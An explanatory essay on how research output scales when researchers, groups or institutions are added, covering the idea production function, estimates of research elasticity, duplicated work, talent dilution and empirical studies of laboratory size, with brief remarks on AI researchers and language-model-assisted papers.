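# How research output grows when researchers or institutions are added, and what changes if the new researchers are AI systems

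## What counts as research output, and in how many ways can research capacity be added?

Research capacity is the amount of research that a country, field or organisation can do in a given time. It depends on the number of researchers, their ability and equipment, and the organisations they work in. Economists and sociologists of science have long studied how much more knowledge a society gains when it adds researchers, and whether this depends on where they go. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, a short review of the measurements, notes that a developer might add AI researchers by adding hardware, faster and more cheaply than a country can train people.

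A Canadian programme combines several ways of adding research capacity. In December the Government of Canada (2025) announced that it would spend up to C$1.7 billion over 12 years to attract more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. The largest part, C$1 billion, pays for research chairs, posts for leading scientists and their teams. University Affairs' *Feds launch $1.7 billion international talent attraction program* (2026) puts the number of chairs at 100, and each is worth C$4 million or C$8 million over eight years. Another C$400 million goes to laboratories and equipment, C$120 million to early-career researchers, and C$133.6 million to as many as 600 doctoral students and 400 postdoctoral researchers.

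A doctoral award costs C$120,000 in total, so the money for one of the larger chairs would support 66 doctoral students. The government could also have founded a new research institute, but all four streams work through existing institutions. It is hard to say whether dividing the money differently would have produced more knowledge, partly because "more knowledge" is hard to define.

### Four routes to the same headcount

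A hypothetical research system has ten institutions, each with 100 research groups of ten people. A research group here means a leader and the people they direct. An institution is an organisation that contains many such groups and provides shared facilities, hiring, funding and rules. The system employs 10,000 researchers, and a funder can pay for 1,000 more, or for something equivalent.

| Route | What changes | Resulting capacity |
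|---|---|---|
| More workers in each group | Groups grow from 10 people to 11 | 10 × 100 × 11 = 11,000 |
| More groups in each institution | Each institution has 110 groups | 10 × 110 × 10 = 11,000 |
| More institutions | An eleventh institution opens | 11 × 100 × 10 = 11,000 |
| Better or faster workers | Each person does 10% more | 10 × 100 × 10 × 1.1 = 11,000 |

The four routes are worth the same on paper, but in practice they create different demands. An eleventh group member takes some of the leader's time. A new group brings its own leader, who may choose a new direction, but it shares buildings and administration with neighbouring groups. A new institution has to build its own. Hiring better workers doesn't change the organisation's structure, but a funder may have to pay much more for them or may not find them at all.

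Real programmes combine these routes. Canada's research chairs add groups and are meant to attract better leaders, its doctoral awards add workers to groups, and its equipment funding should make everyone in the laboratory faster. AI systems could also be added as members of human groups, as whole new groups, or as tools that make existing researchers faster.

### Returns to scale and the scaling exponent

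Returns to scale describe how output responds when all inputs grow in the same proportion. A university that doubles its staff, laboratories and budget has constant returns if its output exactly doubles, increasing returns if output more than doubles, and decreasing returns if output less than doubles. If the university doubles its staff but buys no new microscopes, people will queue to use them, and if output then less than doubles, the cause is a shortage of equipment rather than decreasing returns to scale.

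Researchers often condense the relation between size and output into one number. Taylor, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *The Scalability, Efficiency and Complexity of Universities and Colleges*, used a power law for this purpose in a study of 5,802 American institutions. With Y for output, X for size and k for a constant, it has the form

Y = k × X^a

The power a is the scaling exponent. When size doubles, output grows by a factor of 2^a, which is 1.87 for an exponent of 0.9, 2.00 for 1.0 and 2.14 for 1.1. These small differences compound. After ten doublings, size has grown 1,024-fold, while output has grown 512-fold with an exponent of 0.9 and 2,048-fold with an exponent of 1.1. Taylor and colleagues cite the well-known case of cities, where the number of patents grows with population with an exponent of about 1.15, so a city twice as large produces about 11% more patents per resident.

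If Y is a cost, the interpretation of the exponent reverses, and a value below 1 means that each unit gets cheaper as the organisation grows. Using a single exponent also assumes the same response at every size, whereas an organisation may gain from growth up to some threshold and lose from it afterwards. A result at one level need not hold at another, since a country could in principle have too few universities, most of them too large. Of the eight studies that AI Impacts reviewed, the two that compared countries found mostly increasing returns, while those that compared universities or departments gave mixed results.

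The scaling exponent describes how research output varies across organisations of different sizes. A separate exponent, the research elasticity λ, describes how much faster a whole field advances at a given moment when its research effort grows.

### The average researcher and the next one

A funder who adds researchers needs to know their marginal output, meaning what the next researcher adds to the total. Most comparisons give average output, the total divided by the number of researchers. Under the power law, average output is k × X^(a−1), and marginal output, the slope of the total, is a × k × X^(a−1). Marginal output is therefore a times the average, so the next researcher adds 90% of what the average researcher produces if the exponent is 0.9, and 110% if it is 1.1. The figure can exceed 100% because marginal output includes the newcomer's effect on colleagues' output.

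That calculation treats all researchers as equally able. If a field already employs the most able people it can find, the next recruits will tend to be weaker, an effect known as talent dilution. Suppose 100 researchers produce one unit each and ten recruits produce half a unit each. Total output rises from 100 to 105 units, but average output per researcher falls from 1.00 to about 0.95, although none of the original 100 has become less productive. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that research had become harder.

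The average ability of researchers may have fallen substantially as the research sector has grown. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) reached this conclusion in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* by combining a model of who chooses a research career with data on earnings. They argue that the fall in ability explains a substantial part of the long decline in output per researcher, which other economists take as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Their estimate relies on the strong assumption that earnings reflect research ability. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the next thousand researchers will be as productive as the last thousand.

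### Measures of output and their faults

Most studies count papers, citations or patents, because knowledge can't be measured directly. Some instead track technical progress, using quantities such as the productivity of an economy or the efficiency of a computer program.

Paper counts mismeasure research output most clearly when two teams make the same discovery. The model in Dasgupta and Maskin's *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) assumes that society benefits only from the best result among competing teams. If two teams produce results of value x1 and x2, society gains the larger of the two, not the sum. Dasgupta and Maskin saw "no value added" in making the same discovery a second time, though they set independent confirmation aside as a separate matter.

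Parallel work can be worthwhile because it can raise the chance of solving a problem. Suppose two teams work on the same problem and each has a 50% chance of success. If their methods are so alike that they succeed or fail together, the chance of a solution stays at 50%, but if their chances are independent, it rises to 75%. If each success produces one paper, the expected number of papers is one in both cases, so counting papers would not reveal the difference. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that society should usually back several projects on a problem worth solving and accept some duplicate successes. Economists call the loss from such overlap "stepping on toes".

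Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what happens to duplicate projects in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A central database in this field shows when separate teams have solved the same structure. They found 1,611 races in which the losing team had finished its work before the winner's result became public. Losing made a project only 2.6% less likely to be published. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers, or 44% of the pair's total. A count of papers would therefore record nearly two discoveries when science had gained one discovery and a check on it. Only about 5% of the projects in the database were in such late races, but teams that gave up earlier often leave no trace, so the full extent of duplication is unknown.

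Citations also depend on a laboratory's reputation. Hill and Stein found that when a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one to a structure, it received 65% of the two papers' combined citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Large institutions are often well known, so measuring output by citations may make an effect of reputation look like an effect of size.

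Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have added a newer problem by making papers easier to write. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are manuscripts that scientists post online, usually before peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among preprints without signs of AI assistance, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted ones. Polished prose used to be a rough sign of careful work, but it is becoming less reliable as the number of manuscripts climbs. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in 2.5 million papers that growth in the number of papers sped up after 2022 in computer science and physics, while most of the other traits measured,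 such as variety of vocabulary and density of scientific terms, kept to their earlier trends. Because these traits describe only the text of a paper, they cannot be used to determine whether the extra papers contain extra knowledge.

*Estimating Idea Production*, a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), points out that changes in patent law can raise or lower the number of filings even when research itself hasn't changed. It also notes that some studies treat patents as an output of research, while others use them to measure the effort that goes into it.

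Technical progress seems closer to what a funder wants, but analysts usually have to infer it. The common measure for a whole economy is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. For China between 1978 and 2004, Erdil and colleagues report productivity growth of 3.6% a year using one set of economic data and roughly zero using another. A narrower measure, for software, is how much less computing a new version of a program needs to perform as well as the old one. But an improvement may greatly reduce the computing needed for large problems and only slightly reduce it for small ones. Analysts must also decide whose work to count. Progress in computer chess could be credited to the few people who write the leading chess programs or to everyone who works on game-playing software, and the two groups may have grown at very different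 rates. Faster computers may also deserve part of the credit.

### Size and the effect of adding people

Even with a perfect measure of output, comparing large and small groups may not show a funder what enlarging a group would do. Large groups may produce more per person because size helps them, because able researchers prefer to join them, or because earlier success brought in the money with which they grew. In the last two cases, a funder who enlarged an ordinary group would not get the same gain in output per person.

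*Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) tested, in 183 academic fields, whether differences in the quality of researchers could explain any link between a group's size and its productivity. In 59 fields, they could. In the other 124, quality was much the same in small and large groups, so size is a more credible explanation for any difference in productivity.

There is a similar dispute about making workers faster. Kusumegi and colleagues compared scientists' output before and after the first sign of a language model in their manuscripts, with other scientists as a control group. Adoption was associated with 36% to 60% more manuscripts, depending on the preprint server. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) objected that the study dated adoption from the first month in which a detector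 flagged one of the scientist's papers. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers by definition, and months without flags tend to have fewer papers, so output afterwards looks high by comparison even if nothing has changed. When Renault and colleagues replaced the detector with random flags, they still found an apparent rise of about 35%, compared with about 43% using their version of the detector.

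Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the random flags had occurred at different rates from the real detector's flags. With the rates matched, the rise found with the real detector was still about 13% above that found with the random flags, and about 20% above it under a stricter threshold. Other designs that avoid the dating problem gave increases of 7% to 25%. The objection therefore removes a good part of the original figure, but a positive association remains. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that language models caused it, because scientists choose whether and when to adopt them.

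## How much faster does a field advance when it has more researchers?

Studying a whole field avoids some of the difficulty of comparing small and large groups, because researchers who move between groups don't change the field's total. But each field has only one history, in which the number of researchers, their equipment and the stock of knowledge mostly grew together, so their effects are hard to separate.

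### The idea production function

Economists summarise such a history in an equation known as the idea production function. Erdil and colleagues trace the usual version to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. It has the form

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the field's level of technology, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip or the harvest from a hectare of land. The field's pace is the growth rate of A, the percentage by which it rises in a year. S is research effort, usually the number of researchers or the money spent on them, and α is a scaling constant. The exponents λ and β describe different kinds of diminishing returns.

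The research elasticity λ describes how adding researchers immediately affects a field's pace. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles, usually explained by researchers duplicating each other's work, known as the "stepping on toes" effect.

The exponent β describes how research productivity falls over time as ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half the percentage growth once technology has doubled. Adding researchers doesn't change β, but it makes productivity fall sooner, because a larger workforce uses up the easier ideas faster.

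The table shows how much λ matters. Its last column gives the increase in researchers a field would need to double its pace.

| λ | Pace with 2 times the researchers | With 10 times | With 1,000 times | Increase needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 5.6 times | 178 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 16 times | 5.7 times |
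| 0.2 | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 4 times | 32 times |

These multiples apply only at the moment when the researchers join. Suppose a field advances by 1% a year and then gets ten times as many researchers, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.33. Its pace jumps to 5.6% a year. If the workforce then stays the same size and just as able, the pace still falls to about 2.4% after ten years, when technology is 43% above its starting level. To hold the pace at 5.6%, the field would have to keep adding researchers.

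### The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Paul Romer's influential 1990 model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. In that model, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, and doubling the number permanently doubles the growth rate. Research effort in the United States has grown a great deal since then, but economic growth has not sped up.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined this mismatch in the economy as a whole and in a range of industries, products and firms. They measured research productivity by dividing each case's growth rate by its research effort. In every case, effort rose substantially and productivity fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time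 of the study as in the early 1970s. They also studied crop yields and life expectancy. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and found the same pattern.

The chip figures give a rough estimate of β. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, it doubles about 20 times in four decades. Research effort therefore had to double only about once for every five doublings of technology, which puts β at about 0.2 if λ is 1.

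In this calculation, ideas have become "harder to find" only in the sense that each researcher now raises the transistor count by a smaller percentage. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before, so the twentieth adds about half a million times as many as the first. Measured by transistors added, a chip researcher has become far more productive. Economists prefer percentages because they want to explain exponential growth, but someone who cares about absolute gains could read the chip industry's history as a success.

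Bloom and colleagues could only study fields where they could measure progress and count the research effort, and they ruled out many candidates because the effort couldn't be counted. The price of artificial light, for example, fell because of work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and nobody knew how to add up all the relevant research. Their cases therefore come from fields with fairly clear boundaries, and β could be quite different in a field that relies on discoveries made elsewhere.

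A more basic objection is that economic growth can be slow even when discovery is not. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separated the two by linking American patents to census records of firms from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the same mismatch, with spending on research and development (R&D) roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier work often relied on, though counts that gave more weight to influential patents rose even among those companies.

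Fort and colleagues then asked whether patents had become less useful to the firms that held them. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over time. The growth that patents did not account for did decline. This could be due to changes in regulation or competition, or to firms benefiting less from one another's ideas. An economist who measures A by economic growth would wrongly attribute any such change to β.

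Patents are an imperfect measure because they cover only some ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas firms don't patent may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find. Their objection is also weaker for chips than for the economy as a whole, because the number of transistors on a chip is a physical quantity whose growth can be measured even when the economy is slow. They also object that one can always fit the equation to the data by choosing a different β for each industry and period. I think that is a reason not to apply one field's β to another, but it doesn't show that chips are as easy to improve as they used to be.

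### Why long-run growth reveals only a ratio

Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as if each researcher contributed equally to the pace of progress, which sets λ to 1. They therefore attribute all of the observed decline to β. Other combinations of λ and β would fit the same history just as well.

The reason is simple algebra. If a field's growth rate stays constant, S^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant too, so S^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. This requires

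λ × (growth rate of S) = β × (growth rate of A)

and dividing one side by the other gives

λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of S)

Suppose that technology has long grown by 1% a year and research effort by 3.1% a year. The ratio λ/β is then 1/3.1, or about 0.32. This ratio fits a λ of 1 with a β of 3.1, a λ of 0.75 with a β of about 2.33, a λ of 0.4 with a β of 1.24, or a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.62. An economist who knows only the two growth rates can't tell whether researchers seriously obstruct one another while ideas get slightly harder to find, or the reverse.

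More data of the same kind doesn't help much. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, their logarithms follow straight lines over time, so a statistical analysis can't separate their effects. Doing so requires data from periods when research effort changed abruptly while technology had hardly changed.

The ratio λ/β is enough to estimate the long-run effect of adding researchers. In the earlier example of a field that gets ten times as many researchers, technology eventually ends up about 2.1 times as high as it would have been otherwise, since 10^0.32 is about 2.1. Every pair of values with the same ratio gives this result, but the pairs differ in how soon the gain arrives. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.33, the field's technology has grown by 43% after ten years, compared with 24% with λ = 0.4 and β = 1.24. A government that wants a vaccine within five years therefore needs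 to know λ as well as the ratio.

### Attempts to measure λ

Many economists have estimated λ directly by comparing countries, industries or years in which research effort grew at different rates. Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled such estimates in a meta-analysis and found an average of around 0.2. Taken at face value, this means that doubling research effort raises the flow of new knowledge by only about 15%, and that doubling the flow requires a 32-fold increase in effort.

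There are reasons to treat the 0.2 estimate with caution. The meta-analysis found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some kinds of results more readily than others. Estimates also varied with study design, and were higher in studies that measured research effort by labour and lower in those that covered only rich countries.

The estimates were also higher in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique that looks for changes in research effort with an outside cause. This matters because ordinary estimates can be too low when data on research effort are poor. If the figures for S contain a lot of random error, much of the apparent variation in effort isn't real, so progress doesn't respond to it. Patent filings, for example, also respond to changes in the law, and Erdil and colleagues point out that using them to measure effort would produce a very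 low λ.

Fort and colleagues followed individual firms over time and measured how the number of patents changed when a firm changed its R&D spending. Between 1977 and 2016, the increase in patents associated with doubling R&D spending rose from about 20% to about 39% (an elasticity of 0.26 rising to 0.48). Comparing each firm with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as location or reputation. It doesn't show that the spending caused the patents, because a firm may spend more when it sees a promising opportunity.

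These elasticities are also for single firms, and the elasticity for a whole field could be higher or lower. A firm that doubles its research may reach an invention shortly before a rival would have, so its patents may rise by more than the field's knowledge does. It may also make discoveries that help its competitors, in which case its own patents understate the gain. Even so, the rise from 0.26 to 0.48 is hard to reconcile with λ being a fixed property of research.

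### Duplicated work and talent dilution

Duplicated work, equipment shortages and talent dilution can all hold back a growing research workforce. Economists often attribute a low λ to duplication, which they call "stepping on toes."

The effect of weaker recruits could be large. Suppose a field's workforce grows tenfold and its pace 5.6-fold, so λ is 0.75 if S is the number of people. If the recruits are so much less able that the larger workforce does only six times as much effective work, λ measured against effective work is about 0.96. Almost all of the shortfall from a tenfold increase in pace then comes from talent dilution, and very little from duplication. If the recruits were as able as their predecessors, duplication and crowding would have to explain the entire shortfall.

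Ekerdt and Wu attribute a substantial part of the decline in American research productivity to researchers' falling average ability, and they consider this loss temporary. Average ability falls because research takes a growing share of the workforce, and that share can't grow forever. Once it levels off, average ability should stop falling, even if the number of researchers keeps rising with the population. But the loss that β describes, from ideas getting harder to find, continues for as long as technology advances. A forecaster who mistakes falling ability for ideas getting harder to find will therefore be too pessimistic about the distant future.

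Bloom and colleagues tried to deal with part of this problem by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. If a field doubles its budget and wages rise by 20% as laboratories compete for staff, the field can buy only about 67% more labour, and the correction accounts for this. Erdil and colleagues note that the correction may fail when recruits are less productive than existing staff.

Duplication and dilution call for different measures. A funder can reduce duplication by getting researchers to share plans or by supporting neglected topics. It can limit dilution by training people better or by attracting able people who would otherwise have worked in finance. Canada's recruitment programme may help Canadian institutions avoid dilution by bringing in established scientists, but those scientists are already researchers elsewhere. The worldwide number of researchers in their fields rises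 only if the programme brings in people who would have left research, or if their former institutions replace them.

### How far to trust the estimates

Erdil and colleagues review four ways of estimating the equation. Dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort is the easiest but gives only a rough value for the ratio. Linear regression works well with enough data. Maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed history most probable, does best when data are abundant. When data are scarce, Bayesian methods can combine them with prior beliefs about λ and β, but the results depend heavily on those beliefs.

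Even good statistical methods can't estimate λ reliably from a short, uneven history, because one large advance can dominate a decade of data. The computing that Stockfish, a leading chess program, needed for a given strength of play fell steadily between 2013 and 2024, except for one large drop in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. If the number of developers had happened to grow just before that drop, λ would look high, and if it had grown just afterwards, λ would look low.

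Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should, at minimum, make the equation fit the history of technology better than it does with λ set to zero. Often no available measure meets this standard. Researchers in such a field still contribute to progress, but the data don't show how progress varies with their number. A precise estimate of λ for that field probably gets most of its precision from assumptions.

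Estimates also depend on which inputs are counted and how output is measured. An analysis of software that leaves out the growing amount of computing available for experiments may attribute the effects of that computing to programmers. On the output side, some models of the economy exclude the part of productivity that reflects how well firms use existing technology. This leaves less growth for new ideas to explain, which lowers the estimated return to research.

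I think λ for human research is very probably below 1, because duplication and dilution both lower it. I would not put much weight on any particular value. The average of 0.2 may be too low because of errors in the data, and values near 1 would require large research workforces to coordinate almost perfectly.

The uncertainty about λ is tolerable for a modest expansion. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 1.15 if λ is 0.2 and by 1.68 if it is 0.75, so the higher estimate is about 1.5 times the lower. With a thousand times as many researchers, the estimates are about 4 and 178, a 45-fold difference. The gap widens because a thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings, and the equation applies the same λ to each one.

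λ may not stay the same over such a range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in output caused by a 1% change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. This is a local measure, like the slope of a road at one point. The paper notes that models of this type often assume λ and β are constant, but it does not make that assumption. λ might be close to 1 in a field with few researchers, where newcomers can work on problems that nobody has touched. It could be much lower once the field is crowded, or once most of the remaining work must be done in sequence.

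How quickly a field adds researchers may matter as much as how many it adds. Research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). At 5%, it takes about 14 years to double and about 140 years to grow a thousandfold. That gives universities time to train people, manufacturers time to build instruments and crowded fields time to split into new ones. A field that multiplied its researchers within a year or two would not have that time, so estimates of λ from periods of slow growth could be too high for such a field.

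## Does a larger research group produce more per member?

The research elasticity λ treats all the researchers in a field as one pool, but most recruits join a research group whose leader already directs other people. Studies since the 1960s have reached conflicting answers on whether larger groups produce more per person. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, classifies 12 studies of research teams by their overall result. Three found increasing returns, three found constant returns, three found diminishing returns, two found that returns rise and then fall, and one had no clear result.

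If output per member rises with group size, a funder has reason to support a few large groups; if it falls, the funder has reason to support many small ones. If it stays the same, the funder could choose groups on grounds other than size.

### Constant returns in biomedical laboratories

Cohen (1991), in *Size, Age and Productivity of Scientific and Technical Research Groups*, argued for constant returns. His main evidence came from 127 laboratories of one to 46 scientists at three biomedical institutions: Rockefeller University in New York, the US National Cancer Institute and the National Institute for Medical Research in London. He used annual reports to count each laboratory's scientists in one year and its publications in a slightly later year. Each additional scientist was associated with about 1.1 more publications a year, regardless of the laboratory's size, and this rate was similar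 at all three institutions. Cohen concluded that there was no reliable evidence for a best group size.

He also reanalyzed data from earlier studies that had claimed to find one. A study of Pakistani government laboratories had recommended keeping most of them below 100 scientists, but it had apparently compared two-year publication totals from the early period, when the laboratories were small, with one-year totals from later, when they were large. Publications per year rose in proportion to the number of scientists.

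Another study had grouped biochemists by joint authorship, placing two people in the same group if a chain of co-authored memos connected them. Productive scientists tend to collaborate widely, so this method puts them together in large groups, and the largest group did look unusually productive. When Cohen left it out, output was almost exactly proportional to group size. He distinguished such studies from those that define groups by staff lists, which include people who publish nothing.

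### The leader's share

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, found that larger groups of British biologists published more papers in total but fewer per member. They emailed 2,849 group leaders, and 398 of those who replied had been at the same institution for five years. The average group had 7.3 people, including the leader, and had published 22 papers in that time. The number of papers scaled with group size to the power of 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48% more papers.

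Cook and colleagues then looked for the cause. They fitted a straight line to the number of papers, leaving the leader out of the count of members:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × members

Curved lines did not fit significantly better than straight ones, so each extra member went with about the same number of extra papers in small and large groups. Output per person falls as a group grows because its one leader's larger contribution is averaged over more people.

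| Members besides the leader | Papers in five years | Papers per person, including the leader | Papers added by the next member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 19 | 46.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

This brings the British result closer to Cohen's. He fitted lines that started at zero, which assumes that the leader adds no more output than any other scientist. Cook and colleagues also suspect that his samples were too small to reveal a difference. Neither study found that members become less productive as a group grows.

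The figure of 10.1 papers probably overstates what leaders would publish alone. Cook and colleagues recorded group size on a single day but counted papers from the previous five years, so a group's count could include papers by three postdoctoral researchers who had just left. Random errors in group size flatten the line and raise its starting point, which shifts credit from members to the leader.

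Each additional postdoc was associated with 3.48 more papers over five years, compared with 1.53 for a PhD student and 1.98 for other researchers, mostly research assistants. Technicians had no detectable effect on the number of papers, although their work may free other members to write. The gap between postdocs and students was smaller and not statistically significant for papers on which the group leader was first or last author, the usual positions for the head of a biology project.

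Papers from larger groups also received slightly more citations each, with an exponent of 0.12. Because citations per paper are an average, any rise is a gain on top of the extra papers, although Cook and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns too. Adding this exponent to the one for number of papers gives roughly 0.7 for a group's total citations, so the total still grows less than proportionally with group size.

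Cook and colleagues conclude that funders would get more papers by supporting more leaders with small groups, unless a junior member costs less than 20% of what a leader does. The formula gives almost the same threshold, since 1.9 is about 19% of 10.1. They acknowledge that hiring more leaders would probably lower their average quality, and that some research needs a large group.

### Claims of a best size

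Grant's *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate* reports that an early draft of the British study put the ideal laboratory at 10 to 15 members, based on citations and the standing of the journals. Mark Pallen, a microbiologist at the University of Warwick, was not convinced. The published version does not make this claim about ideal size.

A better-known claim, about funding, came from Jeremy Berg, then director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). He compared the NIH funding of 2,938 investigators in 2006 with the papers linked to their grants from 2007 to mid-2010. NIGMS (2010) reported that the median number of papers rose with funding up to a peak at around $700,000 a year. The institute's *Advisory Council Minutes, September 20-21, 2010* (2010) put the peak at around $800,000, while Cook and colleagues give $750,000.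 The institute took the result as support for its existing policy on grants to well-funded laboratories.

Berg had grouped investigators by funding and plotted each group's median. Two months later, in *Another Look at Measuring the Scientific Output and Impact of NIGMS Grants*, Berg (2010) plotted every investigator separately and described a plateau instead of a peak. The correlation between funding and papers was 0.14, so funding accounted for about 2% of the variation in output. Cook and colleagues objected that Berg had not tested whether the peak was statistically significant. They thought the data better supported the simpler conclusion that laboratories with little funding are relatively productive.

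Even that conclusion needs care, because Berg's data covered only NIH funding. A laboratory with a small NIH grant and a large private one would have looked cheaper to run than it was. Funding is also a poor guide to headcount, since two laboratories with the same budget may spend very different shares of it on equipment. Berg himself advised some scepticism about the first analysis, so it is weak evidence for a limit on group size.

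### Able leaders attract members

All these comparisons can mislead if better leaders have larger groups. Suppose each member adds one paper a year. A leader who would write ten papers alone attracts ten members, and a leader who would write three attracts three. Their groups publish 20 and 6 papers. The larger group has seven more members and 14 more papers, so each member appears to add two papers, twice the true number. Output per person, counting the leader, is also higher in the larger group, at 1.8 papers compared with 1.5, which looks like increasing returns.

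In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of talent and labour. They divided the papers of 78,802 professors at 262 American universities into those written with junior members of the professor's group and all others. Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in 12 disciplines where they usually publish with their groups, and 1.05 in 13 other disciplines. The number written without group members was similar in both sets of disciplines, at 0.74 and 0.78 a year.

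In the group-based disciplines, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had on average 4.2 times as many funded graduate students and postdocs per professor as the least prestigious tenth. But individual group members were hardly more productive at elite institutions. Zhang and colleagues infer that professors there publish more mainly because they have more people working for them.

They also examined 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career, matching them statistically on discipline, earlier output and group size. Three to four years after the move, those who had gone to departments with more funded labour had on average 0.9 more group members than those who had gone to departments with less. This suggests that group size depends on a professor's surroundings as well as ability. The comparison does not measure how many papers the additional members produced.

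Zhang and colleagues go too far in ruling out greater skill as a reason that researchers at elite universities publish more. With each step up their ten-step prestige scale, researchers published 0.06 more papers a year with group members and 0.04 more without them, so about 40% of the increase did not involve group members. Zhang and colleagues also counted only junior coauthors at the same address as group members, which left out students who never published. This definition makes group size depend partly on output, as Cohen had warned.

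Comparing successful and unsuccessful grant applicants also reduces selection bias. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011) covered all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a gain of 7%. Unsuccessful applicants may have found money elsewhere, so the gain does not measure the return on $1.7 million of extra spending. The small gain still suggests that much of the difference in output between well-funded and poorly funded laboratories does not come from the grants.

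### Coauthors and shared credit

Some studies measure labour by the number of coauthors. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (Petersen and Riccaboni, 2012) compared the number of papers that 300 physicists published each year with the number of different coauthors they had. The number of papers was roughly proportional to the number of coauthors raised to a power, which was 0.68 for the 100 most cited physicists, 0.52 for another 100 highly cited ones and 0.51 for 100 assistant professors. Twice as many coauthors therefore went with about 60% more papers in the top group and just over 40% more in the other two.

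Petersen and Riccaboni suggest that management, coordination and training reduce the return on each additional coauthor, and that top scientists may be better managers. A leader who spends 20 hours a week on supervision can give four members five hours each, but 20 members only one hour each, unless senior members take over some of the supervision. Most of the British groups had fewer than ten people, so they may have been too small for a shortage of supervision to show.

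However, the number of coauthors is a poor measure of group size. A single paper with 30 authors adds 29 coauthors but only one paper to a leader's record, which lowers the exponent even if most of those authors worked for other leaders. The exponents therefore do not directly measure how enlarging a group affects its output.

The way analysts count joint papers can also change the result. Suppose two scientists could write two papers a year each if they worked alone, or three in total if they worked together. If they collaborate, each can list three papers instead of two, but their combined output falls from four papers to three.

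Bikard, Murray and Gans (2013), in *Exploring Tradeoffs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, found a similar pattern among 661 scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1976 and 2006. They compared each scientist's more collaborative years with the same person's less collaborative years, which removes lasting differences in ability. Working with one other person instead of alone was associated with over 60% more citations per paper. But when each paper was divided equally among its coauthors, a scientist's output was more than 15% lower.

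In small teams, the extra citations more than made up for the lost papers. With citations also divided equally among coauthors, a scientist received about 18 for a year of working in pairs and 15 for a year of working alone. In years when papers averaged four or more authors, collaboration was associated with fewer citations per scientist. The comparison with solo work relies on few cases, since scientists worked entirely alone in only 157 of the 5,964 yearly records. Scientists may also choose to collaborate on their most promising projects.

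Bikard and colleagues then assumed that the scientists wanted as much credit as possible, and asked what division of credit would explain their choices. Giving each of N authors 1/√N of the credit fitted better than giving each 1/N, which would have made large collaborations a poor choice. Under the 1/√N rule, two authors each receive 71% of the credit a sole author would get, or 141% between them, and four authors each receive 50%, or 200% in total. Scientists may therefore gain from working in larger teams even when they would produce more knowledge in smaller ones. A leader whose name appears on all of a group's papers could have the same incentive to keep hiring.

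### What one more member adds

In British biology groups, each additional postdoc was associated with about 0.7 more papers a year and each additional PhD student with 0.3. The average for an additional member was 0.4. Average output per person, including the leader, was 0.6 papers a year, so a new member typically added a little over 60% of that. Cohen's estimate of 1.1 papers a year is higher partly because he counted professional scientists, whereas nearly half the members of the British groups were PhD students.

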